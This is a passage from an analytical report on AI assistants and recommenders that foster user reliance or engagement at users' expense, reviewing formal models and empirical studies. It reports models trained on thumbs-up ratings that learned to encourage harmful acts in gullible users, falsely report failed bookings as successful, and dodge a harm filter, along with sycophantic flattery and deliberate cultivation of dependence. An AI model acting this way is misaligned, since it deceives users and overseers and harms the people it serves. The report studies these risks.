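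One of the four has η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. Its b is about 0.739, but the formula for ε̂ gives 0.839 because it assumes that only answers follow. If more cultivating messages follow, the reliance added tonight leaves them less room to add more, so the benefit of tonight's message shrinks by 15 per cent a round instead of 5. Constant cultivation can only bring reliance to η/(η+δ), here two-thirds, which is below b, so the assistant never reaches its stopping point and cultivates forever. When b is below η/(η+δ), Oberman finds that reliance hovers around b, with the assistant cultivating below it and answering above it.

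The same reasoning applies to the slow example, where γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. Cultivation continues in every round, but reliance settles at 0.17, compared with 0.90 when nothing fades.

*Optimal Control of the Vidale-Wolfe Advertising Model* solves a similar problem in advertising, finding the most profitable spending plan over a fixed period when market share decays. The solution includes a "turnpike", a path that the best plan joins, follows, and then leaves to meet its final target. This makes Oberman's computed pattern more believable, but it doesn't prove it, because an advertiser can vary spending continuously and the campaign has a known end.

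### What the user loses

In Oberman's smallest example, the user chooses each round between a hard task that they value at 1 and an easy one that they value at 0. In the homework case, the hard task might be working through the equation and the easy one copying the solution. Alone, the user always does the hard task. Both "answer" and "cultivate" steer the user to the easy one, so the user's expected value is 1−ε per round. With the slow example's numbers, a user whose assistant has γ = 0.95 eventually loses 0.47 per round, and one whose assistant has γ = 0.99 loses 0.90. The loss continues after cultivation stops because ordinary answers also steer the user to the easy task.

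Oberman's general measure of the user's position is instead the value that users can guarantee themselves by their own choices, even if the assistant sends the worst possible messages. Oberman proves that this guarantee never improves as reliance rises, provided the assistant can recommend anything the user might have done alone. If the assistant always recommended the hard task, the user's results would not change, but the guarantee would still drop to 1−ε, and those good results would depend on what the assistant chose to recommend.

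Whether that counts as a harm is a philosophical question. Oberman draws on the republican idea of freedom, on which people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, uses a narrower test. People are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgments or actions are not true to their own values. Deferring to someone does not by itself count as disempowerment, and neither does losing the ability to navigate by the stars after acquiring GPS. By this test, a user who relies on an assistant and is well served by it has not been disempowered so far.

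The formula for γ* does not include the user's loss. γ* is the threshold for when building reliance is profitable, and the harm to the user depends on a separate assumption about what the advice leads to.

### Investing in customers, then harvesting them

Economists described a similar pattern in prices decades earlier. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, considered products that are interchangeable until a customer buys one. After that, the customer faces a switching cost, such as the time to learn a new product or the loss of a repeat-purchase discount. Firms can charge these customers more, so they compete hard for market share early on. Arie and Grieco (2014), in *Who Pays for Switching Costs?*, trace the now standard contrast between "investing" in customers and "harvesting" them to this work.

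Suppose two firms sell the same service for two years. The service costs $20 a year to provide, and a customer who switches after the first year loses $10 worth of time. In the second year, the customer's supplier can charge $30, because a rival would have to charge less than $20 to win the customer away. Signing up a customer in the first year therefore brings in $10 of profit in the second. At γ = 0.9, competition drives the first-year price down to $11. The customer pays 11 + 0.9 × 30 = $38 in discounted terms, the same as for two years at $20.

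In this simplest case, lock-in gives firms no power over the customer's total bill. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain why and warn that even small changes to the assumptions can make this result fail. They also point out that the balance between investing and harvesting depends on more than interest rates. A firm that must charge everyone the same price favors harvesting more as its base of existing customers grows.

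Oberman acknowledges the resemblance and lists some differences. In the pricing models, a firm's investment rises steadily with its patience, as in the example above, where the first-year discount is $10 times γ. But Oberman's assistant doesn't cultivate at all until γ passes the threshold, because each cultivating message has a fixed cost.

Another difference, which matters more to users, is that Oberman's user also loses something during the investment phase. The user receives a slightly worse answer, whereas the firm's investment in the pricing example gives the customer a cheap first year. Free access to a chatbot would be closer to that cheap first year, but the model does not include it.

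### Users who look ahead, leave or have a choice

The user in Oberman's model does not see dependence coming. Customers in pricing models often do. In a two-period market with two firms, Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, found that early bargains attract fewer customers when people realise that a firm with a large market share will charge more later. A wary user of an assistant might likewise be harder to cultivate. If wariness halved η in the slow example, the threshold would rise from 0.909 to 0.952. (Models of rational addiction go further and let the user do the planning.)

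The user also cannot leave. Suppose instead that each cultivating message drives the user away for good with probability p, and that plain answers never do. At γ = 0.95, the slow example's first cultivating message has a net gain of 0.09, while losing the user means forgoing 19 from the next round on, so a p of about 0.005, or one departure per 200 such messages, removes the gain. More patience raises this limit on p only a little. The limit is 0.009 at γ = 0.99 and stays below 0.01 however patient the assistant is, because a longer horizon raises the value of keeping the user as well as the value of the user's reliance.

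Adding a rival can reverse the effect of patience. *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices* (Cabral 2008), a draft paper, models two sellers who compete indefinitely for buyers who look ahead. Each seller can offer its own customers and its rival's customers different prices. When only one seller makes it slightly costly for its customers to leave, its average value changes by (1−2γ)/(6(1−γ)) per unit of that cost. This is a gain of 0.10 at γ = 0.3, zero at γ = 1/2, and a loss of 1.33 at γ = 0.9. The seller can charge its locked-in customers more, but the rival's customers want a lower price before they will switch to it. For patient sellers, those with γ above 1/2, the loss from the lower price exceeds the gain from the higher one.

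Lock-in is profitable in other pricing models. In *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, Beggs and Klemperer (1992) also study two firms over an unlimited number of periods, with new customers arriving and some old ones leaving the market, and find that switching costs raise both prices and profits. Cabral attributes the disagreement partly to their assumptions that locked-in customers never change supplier and that firms charge everyone the same price.

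An assistant can treat each user differently, which fits Cabral's model. But Cabral's result also depends on buyers foreseeing the lock-in and demanding compensation for it, and a user who hasn't noticed any growing reliance won't demand compensation. Oberman's conclusion is therefore most plausible for users with little foresight and few alternatives.

### A single number for reliance

Oberman concedes that a single number for reliance oversimplifies, since people trust a system in some areas and not in others. This simplification can hide cultivation. A user might rely on an assistant for algebra, where reliance fades by 10 per cent a round, and for relationship advice, where it doesn't fade. With the slow example's other numbers and γ = 0.93, a model that used the average fading rate of 5 per cent would predict no cultivation, because the threshold would be 0.952. An assistant that could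 treat the two areas separately would cultivate reliance in relationship advice, where the threshold is 0.909, but not in algebra.

Sharma and colleagues' records suggest that the areas do differ. They found the potential for disempowerment concentrated in non-technical conversations, particularly those about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness.

The model also leaves out responses between obeying advice and ignoring it. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Such a driver uses the advice without giving up control, and Oberman notes that people who can do this lose less than the model predicts.

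Another simplification is that only cultivating messages build reliance, when good answers probably build it too. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand dependence on AI chatbots, participants named efficiency, delegation and chronic use as causes. A helpful assistant offers the first two without trying to cultivate reliance.

If plain answers build reliance at half the strength of cultivating messages (0.005 against 0.01) and reliance never fades, the threshold rises from 0.909 to about 0.957. The assistant has less reason to cultivate reliance, because cultivation only speeds up growth that would happen anyway. But reliance now approaches 1 even if the assistant only gives plain answers, so the absence of an incentive to cultivate no longer keeps reliance low.

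### Whether reliance raises approval, and cultivation lowers it

The threshold depends on the assumptions that reliance raises approval ratings (α > 0) and that cultivation lowers them somewhat at first (c > 0). Sharma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on both. They classified more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

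That loosely fits a positive α. The model's α describes one user who rates the same answer higher after becoming more reliant, but the comparison is between different conversations, many of them with different users. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone's reliance over time. The ratings also come only from users who chose to give them.

The extra approval also seems to depend on users not noticing any harm. Ratings were well below average in conversations with signs that users had already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. Ratings were above average where users had come to believe something false, presumably because few of them realised it. If the harm from reliance becomes visible within the conversation, α could be negative.

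The evidence that building reliance lowers reward at first is weaker. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer and supplies the reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies overall. The test did not measure whether disempowering replies also build reliance. If they do, building reliance barely lowered reward on these prompts, if at all.

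A small c would change the conclusion considerably. Cutting c from 0.1 to 0.01 in the slow example lowers the threshold from 0.909 to 0.5, which corresponds to a horizon of only two rounds. At c = 0 the threshold is zero, as Oberman notes. If users prefer cultivating messages to plain answers from the start, c is negative, and even an assistant that optimizes only for the current round will cultivate. The thumbs-up ratings weakly suggest that users have this preference in some personal conversations.

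## The view that the reward signal is at fault

On the third view, the reward signal is at fault. A system that maximizes clicks or ratings will harm users wherever these diverge from welfare, whether it plans one round ahead or a thousand. Oberman's assistant needs patience because cultivation lowers its approval at first. If users prefer the harmful reply from the start, patience no longer matters.

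In the homework example, teaching benefits the assistant only if it raises the student's later ratings. If the student never connects the June exam with October's lessons, those ratings don't rise. The patience threshold then rises to 1, and an assistant with γ = 0.99 gives the answer every night, as a myopic one does. The lesson may help the student a great deal, but the ratings don't reflect that, so counting more nights of ratings doesn't lead the assistant to teach.

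Developers often treat the reward signal as if it were the user's own judgement. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a deployed video recommender, describes feedback signals as direct reflections of "real user preferences" and reports that training on them raised watch time by 0.61 per cent. That increase is good for viewers only if the signals do reflect their preferences.

### Two selves and one feed

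*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models an online platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, but which goes wrong because it infers what users want from what they do. The model is built around the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could reasonably refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

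The user in the model has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to visit, and its net benefit counts as the user's welfare. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. Four quantities describe a visit (Kleinberg and colleagues write p, q and v̄ for the first three).

- Moreishness, m, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. The user then goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
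- Span, s, is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- Value, u, is what an item is worth on average to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead of viewing one item.

A session has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1−s) items on average, by the same sum that gives the horizon. Each of these items brings a net benefit of u − W. In the second part, the user stays only as long as items keep hooking the impulsive self, which adds m + m² + m³ + … = m/(1−m) unwanted items. Each of those costs W and brings nothing. The expected length L and net benefit U of a session are therefore

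L = 1/(1−s) + m/(1−m)

U = (u−W)/(1−s) − mW/(1−m).

The reflective self foresees all this, so the user visits only if U is at least zero. The table uses u = 3, W = 1 and s = 0.5.

| Moreishness (m) | Unwanted items | Session length (L) | User's net benefit (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.81 | – | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that tracks only session length would see it rise steadily up to m = 0.8 and then lose the user entirely. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximizes session length always leaves the user with zero benefit.

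If the user makes the same visit every day, discounted engagement is L/(1−γ), which is largest at m = 0.8 for any discount factor γ. If users took weeks to notice that their visits had become a waste of time, a more patient platform (one with a higher γ) might avoid going above 0.8, but it would still have no reason to stop below it.

That result needs users who come either every day or never. Suppose instead that a user returns the next day with probability 0.9 after a session with no unwanted items, that each unwanted item lowers this probability by 0.1, and that anyone who fails to return is gone for good. With k unwanted items per session, the platform's discounted total is

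(2 + k)/(1 − γ(0.9 − 0.1k)).

The total is largest at k = 4 when γ is below 1/1.1 (about 0.909), and at k = 0 when γ is above that value. A platform that is patient enough therefore removes all the moreishness, as the patience view predicts. So the claim that no horizon helps holds only where future use does not respond to welfare, or responds in the wrong direction because unwanted use becomes a habit.

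### When longer sessions are good for the user

Sessions can also get longer because the content has improved. If m stays at zero and s rises from 0.5 to 0.75, sessions grow from two items to four and the user's benefit doubles from 4 to 8. Raising m from zero to two-thirds also produces sessions of four items but halves the benefit from 4 to 2, so session length alone doesn't show which change occurred.

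Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare when no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Let M be the highest moreishness available, let every item's value lie within h of some central value u₀, and let L* be the session length with the content that is best for the user. The user then loses at most

2hL* + M(u₀ + h)/(1−M).

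With M = 0.05, h = 0.1, u₀ = 3 and L* = 2, the loss is at most 0.56, out of a benefit of about 4. If M is 0.5, the upper bound rises to 3.5, which guarantees very little.

Many cases fall in between, because content that hooks people is often also more enjoyable. Suppose that u = 3 + m, with the other numbers unchanged. The user's benefit rises from 4 to 4.17 as m goes from zero to 0.29, then falls to zero at m = 0.85. Sessions lengthen throughout, from 2 items to 7.7. A platform that began with dull content would at first see engagement and satisfaction rise together, and might conclude too early that they always do.

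Engagement can also be misleading when there is no impulse (m = 0). A single instructional video might have u = 3 and s = 0.5, while a padded series on the same subject has u = 1.5 and s = 0.8. The series keeps the user for five items instead of two, but the benefit drops from 4 to 2.5. The homework assistant that stretches a ten-minute problem to half an hour also increases engagement while reducing the benefit.

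In the model, a well-meant feature can also help on one service and hurt on another. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break reminder as an item that has little moreishness or value and leaves the user's interest intact. If every fifth item in the feed with m = 0.75 is a break with no value or moreishness, sessions shrink from five items to four and the benefit rises from 1 to 2. In the feed with m = 0, the same breaks would cut the benefit from 4 to 3.5.

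### Temptation and enrichment

How long people stay is only part of the matter, since a recommender also affects what they choose. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, split each item's appeal to a given user into enrichment, which is the value the user really wants to obtain, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score,

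λ × enrichment + (1−λ) × temptation,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Ratings follow the same formula with a higher λ, on the assumption that people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. The scores below use λ = 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, the typical values in Anwar and colleagues' simulations. The items' values are invented.

| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
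|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular-science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

A recommender trained on clicks ranks the cat video first, while one trained on ratings ranks the documentary first. Enrichment and temptation can also be calculated from the two scores together. With these weights, enrichment equals (3 × rating score − choice score)/2, or (19.5 − 3.5)/2 = 8 for the documentary. If enrichment had the same weight in choices and ratings, the two equations would be identical, and no amount of data could separate enrichment from temptation.

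A real platform can observe only what it showed, what the user picked and how the user rated it afterwards, so it has to estimate the weights and the choice scores. Anwar and colleagues' method describes each user and item by a short list of numbers, then adjusts these and the weights until the predicted ratings match the real ones and the picked items tend to have the highest choice scores. The platform must also allow for what the user might do instead of using it. The method assumes that the choice scores of these outside options follow a bell curve, and that a brief survey can establish how enriching they are on average.

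The recommender then maximizes the enrichment the user gets from whatever they end up doing, on or off the platform. Recommending the worthiest item can fail because the user may not watch it. One of the three researchers, for example, rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight.

Suppose the user's alternative is online gambling, with a choice score of 5 and an enrichment of 1. If the platform recommends the documentary, the user gambles and gets 1. The user would choose either the cat video or the popular-science show over gambling, getting 2 from the video or 5 from the show. The platform should recommend only the show, because a user who also sees the cat video will pick that instead. If the alternative is revising for an exam, with the same choice score but an enrichment of 9, the best recommendation is the documentary,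 because the user will revise instead of watching it.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, if the platform knows these values and how likely each outside option is, the best plan is to maximize expected enrichment one round at a time. A myopic recommender with the right signal therefore does as well as a far-sighted one. This result is the clearest case for blaming the signal, but it assumes that what users watch never changes their tastes or skills, which is false for a student who is learning algebra.

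In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method produced more enrichment than four alternatives, including recommenders based on clicks and on ratings. When the platform's items were more enriching than the outside options, the click-based recommender beat the ratings-based one because it kept people away from those less enriching options. The method also did best in a test with film ratings from the MovieLens website. But MovieLens records ratings, not choices, so Anwar and colleagues reconstructed the choices and treated their own estimates of the users as the truth. The test therefore shows what the method would achieve if people behave as the model assumes.

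### Training an assistant on thumbs-up

A rating of a single reply can miss harm that builds up across many replies. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who repeatedly asks an assistant for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. Each time, the assistant replies that the other person is probably just busy, which is comforting and may not be wrong on that occasion. Over several weeks, these replies can delay an honest look at the situation, but no single rating penalizes the delay.

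In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated developers training a model directly on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, other language models supplied the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the well-rated replies more likely. The researchers repeated this cycle in four settings.

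| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking help | Not hearing about an error | Report failed bookings as successful, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking it | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse extreme views |

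The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles even though each conversation lasted only one or two turns, so it did not require long-range planning. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm, but training became so unstable that the result is weak evidence of what a better method would do.

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues made only some users exploitable, with background details suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. The average rating is highest when the model treats the two groups differently. Exploiting 2 per cent of users raises the average only slightly, but the reward signal does not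 penalize it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

Two mitigations had limited effect. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful worked better but unevenly. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to nudge users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

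The experiment involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with risky actions was unrealistic. It shows what training can do when ratings are exploitable, but it doesn't measure how often people give such ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test on a deployed chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each version. Training the model to attract "Love" reactions raised their rate by 9.7 per cent in a moderate version and 28 per cent in an aggressive one. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model also started ending conversations unnecessarily, which training on time spent or messages sent would not reward.

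### How people rate agreeable replies

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

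After eight exchanges, participants who used the endorsing assistant were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. A system trained on either of these last two measures would learn to endorse users. The "dependence" in the title refers to trust and stated intentions after a single session, so the experiment doesn't show dependence as this report defines it.

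The comparison also exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was an assistant that disapproved. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral assistant that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In their longest study, 1,364 people either had no AI or discussed personal problems with an assigned assistant in 12 sessions over three weeks. Participants still rated the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than the neutral one throughout, and their feeling of being understood grew faster with it. Total ratings over the three weeks would therefore have favoured the sycophantic assistant, as ratings from a single session did.

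Its users also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral assistant. The measure was exploratory, and Ibrahim and colleagues had deliberately chosen topics on which uncritical support could be harmful. They found no difference in time spent with other people or in emotional well-being. The evidence is therefore stronger that the ratings mislead than that users suffered much over three weeks.

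However, approval doesn't keep rising with flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how well it kept to correct answers when a user pushed back. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions with the resulting assistants.

| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | Respect and satisfaction ratings |
|---|---|---|
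| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Lower than for the other three |
| None | 59.6% | No significant difference from the two flattering versions |
| Agree gently | 44.7% | No significant difference from no instructions |
| Agree strongly | 8.7% | No significant difference from no instructions |

These ratings would discourage a developer from choosing the most candid assistant, but they give no reason to make the model more agreeable than its default, which was already fairly agreeable. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. If tone was the problem, a developer could make the assistant more tactful without making it less accurate, and ratings would be a better signal than they look.

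The wording of the question also affects which replies people prefer. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of personal questions put to chatbots, people favoured the original model's replies over a retrained version's when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version more often, though not by a clear majority. Changing the question requires no extra waiting, unlike collecting feedback in hindsight.

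### Whether any measure of welfare would do better

People disagree about what counts as welfare, and someone has to decide. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that it is what the reflective self prefers, but a person may look back on an unplanned evening of videos without regret. Anwar and colleagues use "enrichment" to mean whatever the user really wants. The difficulty then lies in their assumption that ratings reflect this better than choices do. Anderson and colleagues do not commit to one theory of the good life. They propose an optional mode that would aim at long-term well-being and let users overrule the assistant's objections, and they admit that defaults and labels would still steer people.

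Disagreement about welfare doesn't always affect what a system should do. Suppose a developer combines the homework ratings with scores on a monthly unaided test, giving the test a weight of θ and the ratings 1−θ. Giving answers earns a rating of 8 and a test score of 2, while teaching earns 6 and 7. Teaching has the higher combined score when 5θ exceeds 2(1−θ), which means θ must be above 0.29. A critic might object that the test exaggerates the benefit of teaching twofold. Halving the difference in test scores raises the threshold to 0.44, so a weight of 0.5 favors teaching on either view. The disagreement is much harder to avoid when people differ over which outcome is better, for example whether someone should leave a partner.

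Gaming is a more serious difficulty because it can occur even when everyone accepts the measure. Suppose the assistant finds a third option, drilling the student on the kinds of question the test uses. This earns a rating of 7 and a test score of 8, although the student can solve little else. At θ = 0.5, drilling scores 7.5 and teaching 6.5. The filter in the booking experiment failed in a similar way, since it blocked the crude deception but left a subtler one available. Williams and colleagues expect any form of feedback to be at least somewhat exploitable.

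Anderson and colleagues reply that the engagement and approval signals now in use also affect people's long-run outcomes, and that nobody audits those effects. This is a good reason to try other measures, but it doesn't show that those measures would still work under heavy optimization. How heavily a developer optimizes a measure may matter as much as which measure it chooses. In the test with "Love" reactions, the needless endings were most evident in the version that gave the signal the most weight.

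## The view that users can judge and steer for themselves

Choosing a measure of welfare for other people is difficult, and some economists would say it is mostly unnecessary. People already decide how much to use a service, and they know things about their own lives that no platform can observe. On this view, heavy use is often a considered choice, and users who dislike what a system offers can change it by responding differently. The first claim draws on a 1980s economic theory of addiction, and a recent model of recommendation tests the second.

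### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that people look ahead and follow a consistent plan based on stable preferences. They applied this theory to heroin and cigarettes, but also to work, music, television and religion.

Their theory adds up past use into a stock, S, of which a share δ fades each round:

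S(t+1) = (1−δ)S(t) + use in round t.

The equation resembles Oberman's for reliance, except that here the user decides how much to add to the stock. A larger stock makes further use more enjoyable, so the habit tends to grow. If the addiction is harmful, a larger stock also makes the person worse off at any given level of use, while a beneficial one, such as jogging, makes the person better off. A drinker, for example, gets less from the same glass than before.

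A forward-looking person adds these later effects to the price of using the product today. Suppose an evening on a video app gives a net pleasure of n = 2, after subtracting the value of whatever else the person could have done. Each unit of stock then costs h = 0.2 in every later round, until it fades. If later use stays the same, the discounted cost of one more evening is γh/(1−γ(1−δ)), and it equals the pleasure when

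γ* = n/(h + n(1−δ)).

With δ = 0.05, this threshold is 2/2.1, or about 0.952. A person with γ = 0.9 values the future loss at 1.24 and watches, while one with γ = 0.99 values it at 3.33 and does something else. The formula is the same as Oberman's threshold for cultivating reliance, with n in place of c and h in place of αη. Patience therefore gives an assistant a reason to build a habit and the user a reason to resist one.

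More use today doesn't always lead to more use later, because a larger stock raises the future cost of use as well as the pleasure. Becker and Murphy show that a habit feeds itself only when

(ρ + 2δ)A > B,

where ρ is the person's discount rate, A is how much a unit of stock adds to the pleasure of further use, and B is how much it adds to the harm done by the next unit of stock. With A = 1, B = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, the condition holds for people who discount at more than 5 per cent a round. Less patient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions. If the effect is strong enough, moderate use becomes unstable, and people drift towards either heavy use or none. A temporary shock can then have lasting effects. Becker and Murphy's examples are peer pressure in adolescence and the stress of fighting in Vietnam, and a fortnight of exams might do the same for a student's use of a chatbot.

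The theory implies that heavy or growing use is not in itself evidence of harm. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that unhappiness often causes addiction and that these people would be even unhappier without the product. They also point out that cigarette consumption per person fell by 34 per cent in the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, which is hard to explain if smokers ignore distant consequences.

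Even if all this is right, it shows only that users prefer the product to their other options, not that its design serves them. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, even a consumer who foresees everything can end up with no net benefit from a monopolist's product.

### Plans that people do not keep

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), agree that smokers look ahead. They collected the dates when American states enacted cigarette tax increases and the later dates when the increases took effect. Birth records from 1989 to 1996, which include how much each mother smoked, showed that smoking fell after an increase was enacted but before it took effect. But people who look ahead may still fail to do what they planned.

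To represent this, Gruber and Köszegi add a second factor, β, also between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of everything after the current round:

r₀ + β(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …).

When β = 1, this is the ordinary discounted sum. When β is lower, people are present-biased, and their preferences change when the moment of choice arrives. Suppose that learning to solve an equation on Tuesday takes a student 2 units of effort and brings 2.5 units of later benefit. Take β = 0.7 and ignore γ, which matters little over a few days. On Sunday, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the student weighs 1.4 against 1.75 and plans to learn. On Tuesday, the effort counts in full, so the student weighs 2 against 1.75 and asks for the answer instead.

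People who expect this change of mind are called sophisticated in this literature, and those who don't are called naive. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent of that group had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who expected to stop were still smoking, about the same as the 72 per cent of those who expected to continue.

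Becker and Murphy compare smokers who want to quit with single people who want to marry. They suggest that both will act once they find a way to make the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that failed attempts to quit may just be experiments in finding one. Gruber and Köszegi concede that learning could explain some repeated attempts, but the average smoker tried to quit every eight and a half months, which seems too often for learning to explain them all.

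Self-control devices are harder for the rational theory to explain. In one study, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above their daily limit. A person with consistent preferences gains nothing by penalizing a choice they don't intend to make. People who know their preferences are inconsistent do gain, but Gruber and Köszegi doubt that markets will reliably supply such devices, because other firms can profit by selling ways around them.

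The two theories predict similar responses to price, and Gruber and Kőszegi's data could not distinguish them. The theories have very different implications for policy. *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (Gruber and Kőszegi, 2002) explains that under rational addiction, governments should correct only for costs to other people, while under present bias they should also count the harm people do to themselves. In the 2001 paper, that harm is about $30 per pack of cigarettes, roughly 100 times the estimated cost to others, and it justifies a tax at least $1 higher. The $30 figure depends on the value placed on years of life, so it has no direct equivalent for a video feed or a chatbot.

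The optimistic view may also be more accurate for some users than others. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than older and better educated ones. This is a reason for caution in applying the view to a homework assistant, whose users are mostly young.

### Refusing tempting content until it stops paying

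Users might still be able to steer a system by choosing what they accept from it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead they would have to look to do so. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays.

Users move first by committing to a rule about which recommendations they will accept. The algorithm then recommends whatever yields the most engagement under those rules. Shirali assumes that the algorithm can infer the rules from its large records of past behaviour.

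In one of Shirali's examples, someone opens a music service while working and wants calm music. The listener is also a fan of singer X, whose songs are absorbing and distracting. Suppose that a recommendation of X leads to L_X = 10 songs and a calm one to L_C = 4. To the reflective self, the whole stretch of listening is worth u_X = 4 with X and u_C = 5 with calm music. (The numbers are invented.)

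If the listener accepts X with probability f, recommending X yields f × L_X songs on average. Calm music, which the listener always accepts, yields L_C. Recommending X to this listener is therefore unprofitable only if

f < L_C/L_X = 0.4.

The listener has to refuse X more than 60 per cent of the time. Refusing it half the time is not enough, because the service still gets five songs per recommendation instead of four.

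The service must also recognise that the listener is working, and whether it does depends on the other listeners. Suppose that 20 per cent of listeners are working and refuse X, while the other 80 per cent are relaxing and always accept it. For an algorithm that optimises only the next recommendation, opening with X yields 8 songs on average and opening with calm music at most 4, so X is the default. If the proportions are reversed, X yields 2 songs and calm music at least 3.2, so people who are working get calm music from the start, however patient they are.

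A more patient algorithm can be worse for this majority. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9 and relaxing listeners accept calm music whenever they get it. Opening with calm music reveals nothing about who is working and yields 40 discounted songs per listener. Opening with X yields 48.8, because the algorithm can give calm music from the next round to anyone who refuses X. So the algorithm tries X on everyone first, although 80 per cent don't want it.

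### The critical horizon

Now consider a working listener who faces X as the default. Accepting X every time is worth u_X/(1−γ), where γ is the listener's own discount factor. Since relaxing listeners never refuse X, a single refusal identifies the listener as working. Refusing therefore brings nothing in this round and calm music from the next, which is worth γu_C/(1−γ). Refusing is better when

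γ > u_X/u_C, or equivalently when the horizon 1/(1−γ) exceeds u_C/(u_C − u_X).

In the example, the patience threshold is 0.8 and the critical horizon is five rounds. The algorithm's discount factor doesn't appear in the condition. Accepting X only some of the time doesn't help, because each time the listener accepts it, they look like someone who is relaxing. At γ = 0.9, always refusing X leaves the listener 5 worse off than hearing calm music throughout. Accepting X 40 per cent of the time leaves them 5.3 worse off, and always accepting it leaves them 10 worse off.

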